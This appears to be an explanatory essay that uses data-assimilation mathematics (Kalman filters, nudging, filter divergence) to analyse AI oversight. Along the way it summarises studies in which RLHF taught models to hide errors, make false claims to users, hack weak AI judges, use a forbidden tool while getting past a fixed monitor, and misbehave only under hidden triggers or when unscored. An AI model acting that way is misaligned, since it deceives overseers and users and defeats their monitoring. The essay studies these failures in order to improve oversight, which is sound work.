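This is the same algebra as Kálmán's test. The unknown return function corresponds to the state, the belief matrix to the sensor matrix C, and the ambiguity to the unobservable part. In both cases, known relationships can make up for missing measurements. In the NumPy example, the developer can compare two visible failures, one with Python installed and one without, and the difference gives the value of Python alone. The only unknown in the silent log is then the value of NumPy, so the ambiguity is zero.

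In data assimilation, a hidden state may affect later readings or die out, but the return function in this model stays the same, so a longer record from the same evaluator never reduces the ambiguity. To reduce it, the developer needs different observations or an evaluator with different beliefs. The matrix B also describes a person's beliefs, which are much harder to calibrate than an instrument, and the unknown here is what people want rather than how the model behaves.

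Lang and colleagues tried the correction with a simulated evaluator. They fitted a reward for each state to the exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of runs, then calculated the best policy for those rewards. The penalties for hidden errors and long logs were both 1.

| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief about a silent log | Standard RLHF | With beliefs modeled | Truly best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
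| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Install openly |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Install openly | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% success | Stop | Default install | Default install |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% success | Verbose install | Default install | Default install |

Modeling the beliefs gave the best policy in every case but the first, where the remaining ambiguity let the algorithm learn a reward function that favors concealment. The second CUDA case has the same kind of ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute its success to luck. A larger margin may also have helped, since the best choice after the drivers was 3.5 points ahead of the next best in that case and only 0.5 ahead in the failed one. The theory guarantees success only for the two NumPy cases.

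### Behaviors that earn the same reward

Concealment wins in the CUDA example because it looks better than an open failure. What happens to a bad behavior that looks exactly as good as the right one? The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives an answer. For two responses a and b, dividing one probability by the other gives

- π\*(a) / π\*(b) = π₀(a) / π₀(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

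If the rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 and the odds stay the same. Running more rounds, each with the latest model as the new reference, doesn't change them either.

The bad behavior can still become more common. Suppose a model asked to repair a program writes a sound repair 30 percent of the time, one that only looks sound 10 percent of the time, and an obvious failure 60 percent of the time. The rater gives both repairs 1 and the failure 0. With β = 0.5, the shares become 62, 21 and 17 percent. As β approaches zero, they approach 75, 25 and 0. The sound repair is still three times as common as the false one, but the false repair has become more than twice as frequent as before because the rater also prefers it to an obvious failure.

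The exact result treats each response as if training could adjust its probability separately. But a neural network uses the same weights for all its responses, so rewarding one also changes the probability of others. Penalizing obvious failures might make the model more careful in general, which would make false repairs rarer even though raters had never spotted one. Generalization can also make behavior worse. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that models which learn to exploit their rewards can become misaligned more broadly.

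Real training also tends to lose variety that the formula would preserve. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports training eight random starting models with yes-or-no rewards. In all eight, nearly every output became valid, but the outputs lost almost all their variety and moved further from the intended distribution. One of two equally rewarded behaviors could therefore crowd out the other.

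Starting frequencies seem to matter in practice. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on math problems graded by AI judges that sometimes accept junk answers, such as a lone bracket. Before this training, they taught the model to produce 14 kinds of junk at different low rates. They then multiplied each kind's starting frequency by the judge's rate of accepting it. In all 12 of the main runs where the model learned to exploit the judge, it first exploited the kind with the highest product. That kind had the highest acceptance rate in only six of those runs. In some runs a better-accepted kind took over later, so starting frequency was a better guide to which flaw came first than to the final mix. Lyu and colleagues used no KL penalty, so this doesn't test the equal-odds formula.

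### How much depends on the assumptions

The least realistic assumption is that we know the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.4 that when the ambiguity is zero, a small enough error in the belief matrix B causes a bounded error in the inferred return function. The bound can be large if B barely distinguishes some return functions, much as a weak coupling magnified sensor noise in the two-variable example.

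In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) acknowledge that nobody forms probabilities over every possible run of a complex system. They instead model beliefs about features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. In a 2017 experiment, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought a simulated hand was holding a ball when it was only in front of it. A developer who knew of this mistake could attribute their approval to grasping, which they believed they saw, rather than to the hand's actual position. The ambiguity in the feedback disappears if the evaluator's beliefs across all observations cover every combination of features that can occur. Lang and Forré suggest building such belief models from large AI models, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

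The evaluator's beliefs could also change as they learn about the agent. An evaluator who knew exactly how the agent behaves, and reasoned perfectly, would judge its average return correctly even without seeing the runs. In the CUDA example, discovering a few hidden failures might raise h above the threshold. But as the second CUDA case shows, a suspicious evaluator would also penalize an agent that had honestly stopped.

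Having few comparisons adds noise. If r and k are both 1 and h is 0.5, the evaluator prefers a hidden failure to an open one 88 percent of the time, which would be obvious after a few dozen comparisons. If h is 0.8, the figure is 55 percent, and a developer would need about 400 comparisons to distinguish it reliably from an even split. More data would make the developer surer of the evaluator's preference, but it wouldn't prevent concealment, since that preference rests on a mistaken belief.

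Theorem 4.5 assumes deterministic observations because without them standard RLHF may not learn the average perceived return exactly. For example, a rater who reads a random sample of an agent's steps could judge the same run differently on different days. But the arithmetic in the proof still applies to any policy that looks better on average but is worse. Theorem 5.2 doesn't require deterministic observations.

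### Tests with real models and judges

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested an AI shopping assistant whose users could see only a product's price. They compared Llama-3-8b before and after RLHF that optimized for immediate user satisfaction. When the assistant had no information about a feature the user wanted, it claimed the product had it 20.9 percent of the time before training and 84.5 percent afterwards. When the assistant had been told the feature was missing, the rate rose from 11.8 to 67.9 percent. The model had mostly stopped reporting the facts faithfully, though it didn't seem to have become much more confused about them. This is close to deceptive inflation, since the false claims looked good to users who couldn't check them.

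In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three small models, acting as agents, search questions and a forbidden tool that supplied the answers. The reward depended only on what a rater would see. All three models used the tool in less than 1 percent of cases before training and in almost every case afterwards. In a role-playing task, however, deception rose from 88 to 93 percent in one model and fell in the other two, so the paper's figures don't support its claim that training drove deception to nearly 100 percent in all tasks.

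They then added a monitor that read the whole run and penalized deception. With a fixed monitor that only gave verdicts, two of the models still used the forbidden tool almost every time, and the third did so in 37 percent of cases. With a monitor that kept training alongside the agent, and a separate model to check what it flagged, use of the tool fell to zero. Reading the whole run was therefore not enough by itself, because the agents learned to get past a fixed monitor.

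A judge can also see everything relevant but lack the time or skill to assess it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to check an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to check a program. After RLHF, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for answers and 18.3 for programs, while the models became hardly more accurate.

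That result is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the stories so short that in roughly 87 percent of cases the model could not have worked out the answer from the text it received. The reward model received none of the story text. When Chandna and colleagues supplied full stories and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and they found no sign of reward hacking. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design.

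A reward model that never sees the story fits Lang and colleagues' theory, but it is poor evidence about ordinary RLHF. The missing story may not even fully explain the original result. When Chandna and colleagues cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and the hacking didn't return. However, they repeated only one of the three training setups and none of the tests with people.

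Experiments with AI judges show the problem more clearly, because researchers can check math answers exactly. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model with a weaker model as its judge. The judge saw the solution but not the reasoning behind it. As training went on, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that the answers that fooled AI judges were ordinary wrong solutions with no special trick, so a judge can reward wrong answers without being manipulated.

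Kenton and colleagues then gave the judge more information by training the same model to act as a critic and argue against each solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 without the critic and 77.3 when training used the true answers, and it stayed high for much longer. But the judge also had to assess the critic's arguments. In early trials without a word limit, the critic learned to write at length and won on almost every problem, because the judge favored longer arguments.

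## How few observations are enough

The AI judges in those experiments graded every kind of answer the model gave. But a deployed AI system has far more conversations than anyone can grade, and some involve situations that no test or rating has covered. Weather forecasters also measure only a small part of the atmosphere, and mathematicians have worked out some conditions under which that is enough.

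### Coarse measurements of a fluid

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. Any such flow is a sum of infinitely many wave patterns, called modes, from large swirls to tiny ripples. In 1967 Ciprian Foias and Giovanni Prodi showed that, in two dimensions, a finite number of these modes determines all the others in the long run (Carlson, Farhat and colleagues, 2024, *Determining Modes, Synchronization, and Intertwinement*). If two flows are driven by the same forces and come to match in those modes, they come to match everywhere.

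This works because friction within the fluid damps small ripples much faster than large swirls. Left to itself, a ripple half as wide dies out four times as fast. Below a certain size, friction removes differences between two flows faster than they can grow, so flows with the same large swirls end up with the same small ripples. Similarly, when a copy of the Lorenz equations receives a record of x from the original, its other two variables come to match the original's.

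Azouani, Olson and Titi (2013), in *Continuous Data Assimilation Using General Interpolant Observables*, turned this idea into an assimilation method, now known as nudging. They run a model v alongside the real flow u and keep pushing it toward the measurements:

- dv/dt = F(v) + μ × (I(u) − I(v))

Here F stands for the fluid's equations, and I(u) is a coarse picture of the flow, such as its average speed in each square of a grid. The difference in brackets is an innovation, and μ acts as a gain. If the grid is fine enough and μ is suitable, the model converges to the real flow exponentially fast, even if it starts from still fluid. μ has to be large enough to stop errors from growing, but if it is too large for the grid, it introduces new errors in the fine detail, which the coarse picture gets wrong.

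The required number of grid squares depends on the Grashof number, G, which is proportional to the strength of the forcing divided by the square of the viscosity. For a flow on a square whose opposite edges join up, Azouani and colleagues prove that a number proportional to G × (1 + log(1 + G)) is enough. Raising G from 1,000 to 2,000 multiplies this by about 2.2. If the fluid sticks to solid walls, their bound grows with G², so doubling the forcing quadruples it. These bounds guarantee enough measurements, but fewer might work in practice. *The number of degrees of freedom for the 2D Navier-Stokes equation* (2021) gives a different bound on the number of determining modes, which agrees with a standard theory of two-dimensional turbulence.

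Azouani and colleagues assumed perfect measurements. Biswas and Branicki (2024), in *A Unified Framework for the Analysis of Accuracy and Stability*, allowed for noise and proved that ensemble Kalman filters can still track the flow, with a long-run error that shrinks to zero as the noise does. Their proof requires sufficiently detailed measurements. It also requires two adjustments that forecasters already used, which are increasing the stated uncertainty of the background and removing spurious correlations between distant or unrelated parts of the state. They could not extend the analysis to three dimensions because at the time nobody had proved that three-dimensional solutions always stay smooth.

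All these results assume the modeler knows the fluid's equations, including its viscosity and forcing, so the measurements only have to supply the starting state.

### Measuring only the errors that grow

A turbulent flow can have a great many determining modes. The Kalman filter needs fewer observations, because it needs measurements only for errors that don't shrink on their own.

The thermometer example shows why. Suppose the thermometer's error variance is 1 and the model multiplies any error by a before the next reading. If the background variance is P, the next background variance is a² × P / (P + 1). What happens to it depends on a:

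- With a = 2, it settles at 3, whether it started at 4 or at 400.
- With a = 1, it keeps falling, but slowly. Starting from 4, it is about 0.1 after ten readings and 0.01 after a hundred.
- With a = 0.5, it falls to zero, and would do so without any readings.

*Degenerate Kalman filter error covariances and their convergence onto the unstable subspace* (Bocquet, Gurumoorthy and colleagues, 2016) proves a general version of this result for linear systems with noisy measurements and an error-free model. In the long run, the filter's uncertainty lies entirely along unstable and neutral directions. Along each stable direction, the variance falls at least twice as fast as the Lyapunov exponent indicates, because variance is the square of error. Measurements therefore need to cover only the unstable and neutral directions.

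Bocquet and colleagues tested this on a linear system derived from a 40-variable toy model of the atmosphere, in which 14 of the exponents are positive or zero. At each step the filter received 15 measurements, each a random mixture of the variables. The remaining uncertainty became confined to the 14 expected directions, although it was unclear whether the uncertainty in the neutral direction would eventually vanish too.

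A sensor on just one variable gave similar results. Each variable influences its neighbors, so a long record from one place contains traces of growing errors elsewhere. An engineer can therefore need fewer sensors than there are directions to correct. But estimating errors in 14 directions from one sensor requires accurate knowledge of how the variables are connected, and weak connections magnify the effect of the sensor's noise.

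The forecaster's initial uncertainty also has to cover the right directions. In the same 40-variable system, when it covered only ten of the fourteen necessary directions, it never spread to the other four, regardless of the measurements.

### When the model keeps adding errors

Real forecasting models have faults that introduce new errors at every step. In *Asymptotic Forecast Uncertainty and the Unstable Subspace*, Grudzien, Carrassi and Bocquet (2017) proved that errors along the stable directions still stay bounded when forecasters leave them uncorrected, but their experiments show that the bound can be too large to be useful.

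The researchers used a ten-variable version of the same kind of system, with three unstable directions, one neutral and six stable. At each step they added random model error with a variance of 1, then calculated how much error would accumulate along each stable direction without correction. Along the least stable of the six, errors shrink by about 4 percent per step on average. If they shrank by that amount every time, the variance would settle at about 12, but it actually averaged about 808. Along the next direction, steady shrinking would give a variance of about 6, but the actual average was 28.

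The difference arises because a direction that is stable on average can be unstable for a while. In the least stable direction, the growth rate averaged −0.043 per step with a standard deviation of 0.142, so errors grew on many steps. A run of such steps amplifies all the errors accumulated so far. With a perfect model, the errors would eventually die out and no new ones would replace them.

Grudzien and colleagues compared these uncorrected errors with the overall uncertainty of a full Kalman filter. Leaving the least stable of the six stable directions uncorrected produced an error variance larger than the filter's under every set of measurements they tried. When the filter measured all ten variables, only the three most stable directions had uncorrected errors smaller than its uncertainty. By that standard, a forecaster would have to correct seven of the ten directions, although only four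 are unstable or neutral.

### Choosing where to measure

Forecasters can add measurements where errors are growing fastest, for example by sending an aircraft to drop instruments into a developing storm. This is called targeted observation. They can find these places with a method called breeding, in which they start a second forecast from a slightly different state, run it for a few days, and repeatedly scale down the difference between the two forecasts to keep it small. The difference gradually takes on the shape of the errors that grow most.

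Carrassi and colleagues applied breeding in their simplified atmosphere, with a fixed network of 125 sounding sites. They used the bred pattern to decide how some of the readings should correct the forecast, an approach called assimilation in the unstable subspace. For the remaining readings, they used a standard method with fixed error statistics.

The combined method cut the average analysis error from 22 percent of the atmosphere's natural variability, with the standard method alone, to 7 percent, which is lower than the instruments' error of 10 percent. The combined method typically corrected nine local error patterns at a time, most of them with a single reading each. An ensemble Kalman filter with 30 forecasts did equally well, but its error doubled to 14 percent with only 20.

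These simulations used a perfect model, which real forecasters never have, so they probably overstate the benefit. They also test the value of using readings well more than they test the value of moving instruments. Grudzien and colleagues tested the choice of measurements more directly, with model error included. In their ten-variable system, measuring the directions in which past errors had grown most gave a much lower forecast error than measuring a fixed set of variables. But measuring new random combinations of variables at each step did almost as well. So it may help to keep changing what one measures, even without knowing where errors grow.

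In an ocean experiment that Carrassi and colleagues describe, an assimilation system that received only sea-surface measurements could not keep the error down, because instabilities developed in deeper water before they showed at the surface. Measuring vertical profiles at well-chosen places solved the problem. More frequent or more precise surface readings might not have helped much if the deep errors were already large by the time they became visible.

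### Too few samples

An overseer of an AI system can lack measurements because the tests include too few examples of each relevant kind of situation, or because they leave out some kinds entirely.

Suppose an overseer checks 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds no misbehavior. If the true rate is p, the probability of finding none is (1 − p)^10,000. This probability is 5 percent when p is about 3 in 10,000, so the overseer can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is about three divided by the number of clean samples. At a rate of 3 in 10,000, there would be 30,000 cases of misbehavior in 100 million conversations.

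The true rate could also be zero, but showing with the same confidence that it is below one in 100 million would take about 300 million clean conversations. The rule assumes that the checks catch every case, so if they catch only half, the upper limit on the rate doubles.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each test by measuring how likely a prompt is to produce misbehavior. A model's answers vary, so a prompt that gets a harmless answer on the first try might get a harmful one on the hundredth. The paper estimates this probability for every prompt in a small test and tracks how quickly the highest values rise as the test gets larger. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to study events like record floods, suggests that each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest probability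 shrinks toward zero by about the same factor.

For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 typically has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The natural logarithm of that chance shrinks in size by a third, from −13.8 to −9.2. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will have a chance of about 0.2 percent, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7 percent. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest values in the test.

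They tested this on several Claude models, using prompts that asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast how likely the riskiest of 90,000 prompts was to produce a specific harmful output. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time, and 72 percent of the time across all the test sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts. An error of up to a factor of ten is large, but the rule of three gives only an upper limit, not an estimate.

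They also forecast whether any of up to 90,000 different system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) would lead Claude to choose a misaligned option in a multiple-choice question, such as an option that gained it power or kept it from being shut down. The forecast of the highest probability that any prompt would give the misaligned option was off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 on the questions where a developer most needs a forecast, which are those where no prompt in the small test had made the misaligned option the more likely one.

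The method assumes that prompts in the test and after release come from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not test cases where the sources differ, and they note that attackers adapt their prompts and people find new uses for a model. Differences between test conditions and real use were also the main reason OpenAI's simulated deployment underestimated calculator hacking so badly.

### Situations that no feedback reaches

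When tests leave out a whole kind of situation, more tests of the same kinds don't reveal how a model behaves there. Retraining the model on the situations that were tested can also make it look better than it is. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Conditional misalignment* using emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave much more widely. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice.

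Researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code until it was broadly misaligned, then tried to repair it with 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. Misaligned answers became very rare on the usual test questions, which have nothing to do with code. But when the system prompt told the model to format its answers as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code training, 0.41 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

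That rate is low, but an overseer testing random conversations would have difficulty finding the misaligned answers. Suppose one conversation in a thousand uses this format and the same rate applies there. In 10,000 random conversations, the overseer would expect 0.04 misaligned answers and have about a 96 percent chance of seeing none. In 100 million conversations, there would be about 410. If the test never included the format, no number of test conversations would reveal these answers.

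The rates were much higher when Dubiński and colleagues mixed the good and bad examples in one round of training. With 20 percent insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but with the Python format, 22 percent of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, the bad examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, mixed with harmless recipes for other food. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked what to do if bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the question was about a fishing trip.

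These researchers planted the bad examples, but bad examples can also arise by accident when a model finds ways to exploit its rewards. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which RLHF likewise left a model misaligned only in certain contexts. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that inoculation prompting substantially reduced emergent misalignment in Anthropic's production training. In this method, the developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that makes the bad behavior acceptable, for example by saying that exploiting the reward is allowed in this task. Training is then less likely to make the model worse in general.

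Dubiński and colleagues found that a model trained with this remedy can still give misaligned answers under some prompts. They trained GPT-4.1 on confidently wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to answer such questions wrongly. When another model had written the wrong answers, repeating the instruction later brought out misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6 percent of the time. When GPT-4.1 had written the wrong answers itself, which is closer to how reinforcement learning works, the rate was 11.6 percent, and similar-sounding instructions no longer had any effect. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped in another version of the experiment.

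Other remedies act before reinforcement learning begins. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes an extra stage of training on specially written documents. Without any remedy, reinforcement learning on a task that rewarded risky advice made models misaligned almost all the time, including on unrelated questions. One set of documents kept misalignment low in every repetition, while inoculation prompting and the other sets each failed in at least one. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), earlier safety training protected some models because they rarely tried the harmful behavior, so the algorithm had few chances to reward it. This effect depended on the design of the training environment, so developers can't always count on it.

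Varied training and testing could in principle close many of these gaps, but *Norms at a Price* (2026) argues that one gap can't be closed this way. A model that always follows a rule gets the same score every time as one that follows it only when its behavior will be scored, so no training based on scores can favor the first over the second. Scoring real conversations doesn't help, because they then become scored conversations too. For example, if a company trains only on conversations with users who don't pay, a model could learn to follow the rule for those users but not for paying customers.

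The argument works only if a model can tell which conversations count. A model would have no cue if a developer picked them at random after they had ended and nothing in them revealed the choice. The argument also covers only training that depends on behavior, so a developer might still be able to tell the two models apart by reading their internal signals.

### Does AI behavior have few unstable directions?

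The results about fluids and filters would be very useful for AI oversight if a few directions accounted for most of the ways a model goes wrong. Overseers could then concentrate on those directions, and errors in the rest would shrink without intervention.

Emergent misalignment is some evidence that a few observations can be enough. If training on insecure code also changes a model's answers about medicine and history, these behaviors probably share some internal cause, so testing one gives some information about the others. The Assistant Axis experiments also support this, since limiting movement along a single direction in the model's internal signals prevented many harmful answers.

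But that direction left much of the variation in harmful answers unexplained, and other experiments suggest that general tests miss important differences. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on several sets of examples of agents using tools. The models had worsened by similar amounts on general tests of truthfulness, bias, toxic language and hazardous knowledge, but they differed clearly in how often they misbehaved as agents. An overseer relying on the general tests would not have known which models were dangerous. Removing the harmful actions from the training examples didn't remove the misalignment, so its source was spread more widely through the data.

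Conditional misalignment is even harder to reconcile with a small number of directions because its triggers are so specific, such as fish for one model and Python strings for another. Dubiński and colleagues also found that on some questions the rate of misaligned answers rose and then fell as they added more insecure code, while the average over all questions kept rising. A single bad disposition could lie behind all these cases, with only the triggers differing. That would make the disposition easier to recognize once it appeared, but an overseer would still have to find the trigger.

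Even if a few directions described most of the differences between models, more than a few could still be unstable. The mathematics depends on how errors change over time, but these experiments mostly compare finished models. In a fluid, friction acts on every small ripple, whether or not anyone measures it, but developers apply the KL penalty only to the prompts they train on. On other prompts, the model's behavior stays in place through generalization, which nobody can yet predict well. Retraining also keeps introducing new changes, as model error does in a forecast, so a deviation that usually fades could still become large.

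The theorems therefore don't justify testing an AI system in only a few ways. The methods for choosing measurements seem more useful, because they don't require the number of unstable directions to be small. Overseers have reason to keep changing their tests, because a fixed set of tests resembles a fixed set of sensors, which did poorly in the ten-variable experiment. Developers know what data they used, so overseers can also target their tests. Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest testing a model on prompts that resemble the most questionable parts of that data.

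Developers could even try a form of breeding by making several slightly different copies of a model, putting them through the same further training, and seeing which differences in behavior grow. Forecasters have to do this with a simulation of the atmosphere, but AI developers could do it with the system itself. The experiment would miss any unstable direction that showed up only in situations the developers didn't think to test. But it would measure growth rates directly, which comparisons of finished models can't do.

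## Filter divergence and overconfident oversight

A filter's estimate can drift away from the truth despite good measurements if the filter gives them too little weight. Forecasters call this filter divergence. It usually starts with overconfidence, meaning the filter's calculated uncertainty is much smaller than its real error. Overseers of AI systems can also become more confident than their evidence justifies, and some of their failures resemble divergence.

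### When the gain falls too low

Suppose a filter estimates a quantity on the assumption that it is constant. The estimate starts at 0 with a variance of 1, and every measurement has an error variance of 1. The gain is then 1/2 for the first measurement, 1/3 for the second and 1/101 for the hundredth. The estimate is therefore the average of the starting value and all the measurements so far, which is the best choice if the quantity really is constant.

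But suppose the quantity actually rises by 0.1 at each step. Leaving out measurement noise, this is the result:

| Step | Truth | Estimate | Error | Gain | Standard deviation the filter reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0.001 | 0.03 |

The estimate rises half as fast as the truth, so the error keeps growing. The reported uncertainty still shrinks because it depends on the number of measurements, not their values.

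By step 100, each reading is about 5 higher than the background forecast, although the filter's own figures imply a typical difference of about 1. A forecaster who looked at these differences, called innovations, would notice that something is wrong, but the basic filter doesn't check them.

Holding the gain at 0.2 fixes most of the problem. Each step adds 0.1 to the gap between truth and estimate, and each correction removes a fifth of the gap, so the gap settles at 0.4 (0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, and a fifth of that is 0.1). But the estimate is also noisier. Measurement errors now contribute a typical error of 0.33 instead of 0.1, so this filter would have been more than three times worse if the quantity had been constant. The best gain depends on how fast the truth changes, and a filter that treats the truth as constant can't estimate that rate.

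### Covariance inflation

The usual remedy is covariance inflation, which increases the background variance before the filter calculates the gain. In the example, multiplying the variance by 1.25 at each step holds the gain at 0.2. An analysis variance of 0.2 becomes a background variance of 0.25, the gain is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2, and the new analysis variance is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. The filter's estimated standard deviation is now 0.45, close to its actual typical error of 0.52. Each measurement's weight falls by 20 percent at every step, so the estimate is never based on more than five measurements' worth of evidence.

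Ensemble filters need inflation even when the model is perfect. *Controlling overestimation of error covariance in ensemble Kalman filters with sparse observations* (Gottwald, Mitchell and Reich, 2011) explains that an ensemble with too few members usually underestimates the uncertainty. Inflation corrects this by moving the members further from their average. Finding a good inflation factor takes extensive trial and error, so some filters adjust it automatically. *Data assimilation for estimating time-varying reproduction numbers* describes a method by Anderson that widens the ensemble when forecasts with little spread keep missing the measurements.

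Inflation can also do harm where there are no instruments. If nothing there reduces the variance, inflating it by a factor of 1.25 per step multiplies it by about 9 in ten steps and 87 in twenty. Gottwald and colleagues therefore designed a filter that limits the uncertainty of unmeasured variables to their natural variability.

### How an estimate can blow up

Ordinary divergence produces a wrong but plausible estimate. In catastrophic filter divergence, the estimate grows too large for the computer to represent, even though the true state stays within its normal range.

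Gottwald and Majda (2013), in *A mechanism for catastrophic filter divergence in data assimilation*, worked out how this happens in a ring of five variables, a small version of a common toy model of the atmosphere. They measured only one variable, with an error variance of 0.01, while the variables' natural variance was about 34. The ensemble had six members. One of their runs went through these stages:

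- Until about time 55.5, the filter tracked the truth well, and its error was sometimes smaller than the instrument's. But the members differed from each other in only about two independent directions, while the system's natural states spread over about four.
- From then until about time 59, the filter lost the truth. The average error was about 18, roughly the distance between two states picked at random. The estimate still looked like a realistic state of the system.
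- The members then lined up almost along a single direction, and by time 62 the numbers had grown too large for the computer.

The last stage follows from the same kind of correction that changed the estimate for the town without a thermometer. For variable i, when only variable 1 has an instrument, it is

- analysis of i = background of i + P₁ᵢ / (P₁₁ + R) × innovation

where P₁₁ is the ensemble's variance for the measured variable, P₁ᵢ is its covariance with variable i, and R is the instrument's error variance. With six members, P₁ᵢ can be large by chance. After a collapse, P₁₁ is too small.

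Suppose P₁₁ is 0.04 and P₁ᵢ is 0.5, although the errors in the two variables are actually unrelated. With R = 0.01, the weight is 0.5 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 10, so an innovation of half a degree moves the unmeasured variable by five degrees when it should not move it at all. With a much noisier instrument, R = 1, the weight would be only 0.48. An accurate instrument therefore makes this failure more likely, whereas ordinary divergence gets worse with noisy instruments. Gottwald and Majda found the most blow-ups at an error variance of about 0.025.

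These corrections can produce a combination of values that the real system would never reach. The model's equations pull such a state back toward normal very quickly. A forecasting program moves forward in small steps, so if the pull is strong enough, the forecast can overshoot by more at each step until its values blow up. Shorter time steps reduced the number of blow-ups but required more computation.

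A long record of success was weak evidence about the risk. Each cycle had the same chance of starting a blow-up, whatever had happened before. In one setting, the filter lasted 3,324 cycles on average, so about 30 percent of runs would get through 4,000 cycles without a blow-up.

Using 400 members prevented the blow-ups, but Gottwald and Majda considered that number impractical. Localization also prevented them, with a small ensemble. It reduces the covariances between variables as the distance between them grows, eventually to zero, so that a measurement corrects only nearby variables. Distant variables in this small system are related, so localization removed some genuine covariances, but it still worked. In weather models, localization can disturb the balance between variables and create artificial waves.

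Multiplying the covariances by a moderate inflation factor made the filter lose track of the true state less often, but a large factor caused many more blow-ups. Inflation multiplies P₁ᵢ as well as P₁₁, so the false correction remains. In the example above, a very large factor would raise the weight from 10 to 12.5.

### A proof that it can happen

Simulations can't completely rule out a programming error or an unlucky choice of settings. In 2015 David Kelly, Andrew Majda and Xin Tong proved that a filter can diverge in this way. *Data assimilation for high dimensional nonlinear forecast problems* (Kelly, Majda and colleagues, 2015) presents their example step by step. It has two variables and two ensemble members. The model rotates the state, shrinks it slightly and rounds it to a grid. The true state is always zero.

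Suppose both members have a first variable of 10 and second variables very close to zero, one slightly above and one slightly below. Because the members have exactly the same first variable, the filter treats it as certain and does not correct it. The measurements differ greatly from the estimate, so the filter assigns the whole error to the second variable and moves it to about −20. The estimate is now about 22 units from the truth instead of 10. The model then rotates the estimate back onto the first axis. If the model also shrinks the estimate by a tenth, both members end up with a first variable of about 20. Rounding makes their first variables exactly equal again, and the next cycle starts with twice the error.

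By the theorem, with suitable settings, the estimate grows exponentially with a probability arbitrarily close to 100 percent. Without the filter's corrections, the model would bring any large state back down, and the two measurements are enough to calculate both variables directly. A stable model and good observability are therefore not enough to prevent this growth if the ensemble's estimate is overconfident and wrong.

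The same group proposed a remedy in *Nonlinear stability of the ensemble Kalman filter with adaptive covariance inflation* (Tong, Majda and Kelly, 2015). Their method adds a number to every variance when either the size of the innovations or the covariance between measured and unmeasured variables exceeds a threshold. Adding to the variances leaves P₁ᵢ unchanged, so adding 1 in the earlier example reduces the weight from 10 to about 0.48. They proved that this keeps the estimate bounded if the model loses energy when its state is large. A bounded estimate can still be inaccurate, but in their simulations the method was at least as accurate as the standard filters.

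### The GPT-4o launch

An overseer can make a mistake like ordinary divergence by discounting evidence that conflicts with an established belief. A possible example is OpenAI's release of an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

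OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, though none named sycophancy as the problem, and the release process had no test for it. OpenAI weighed the good results against the testers' unease and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

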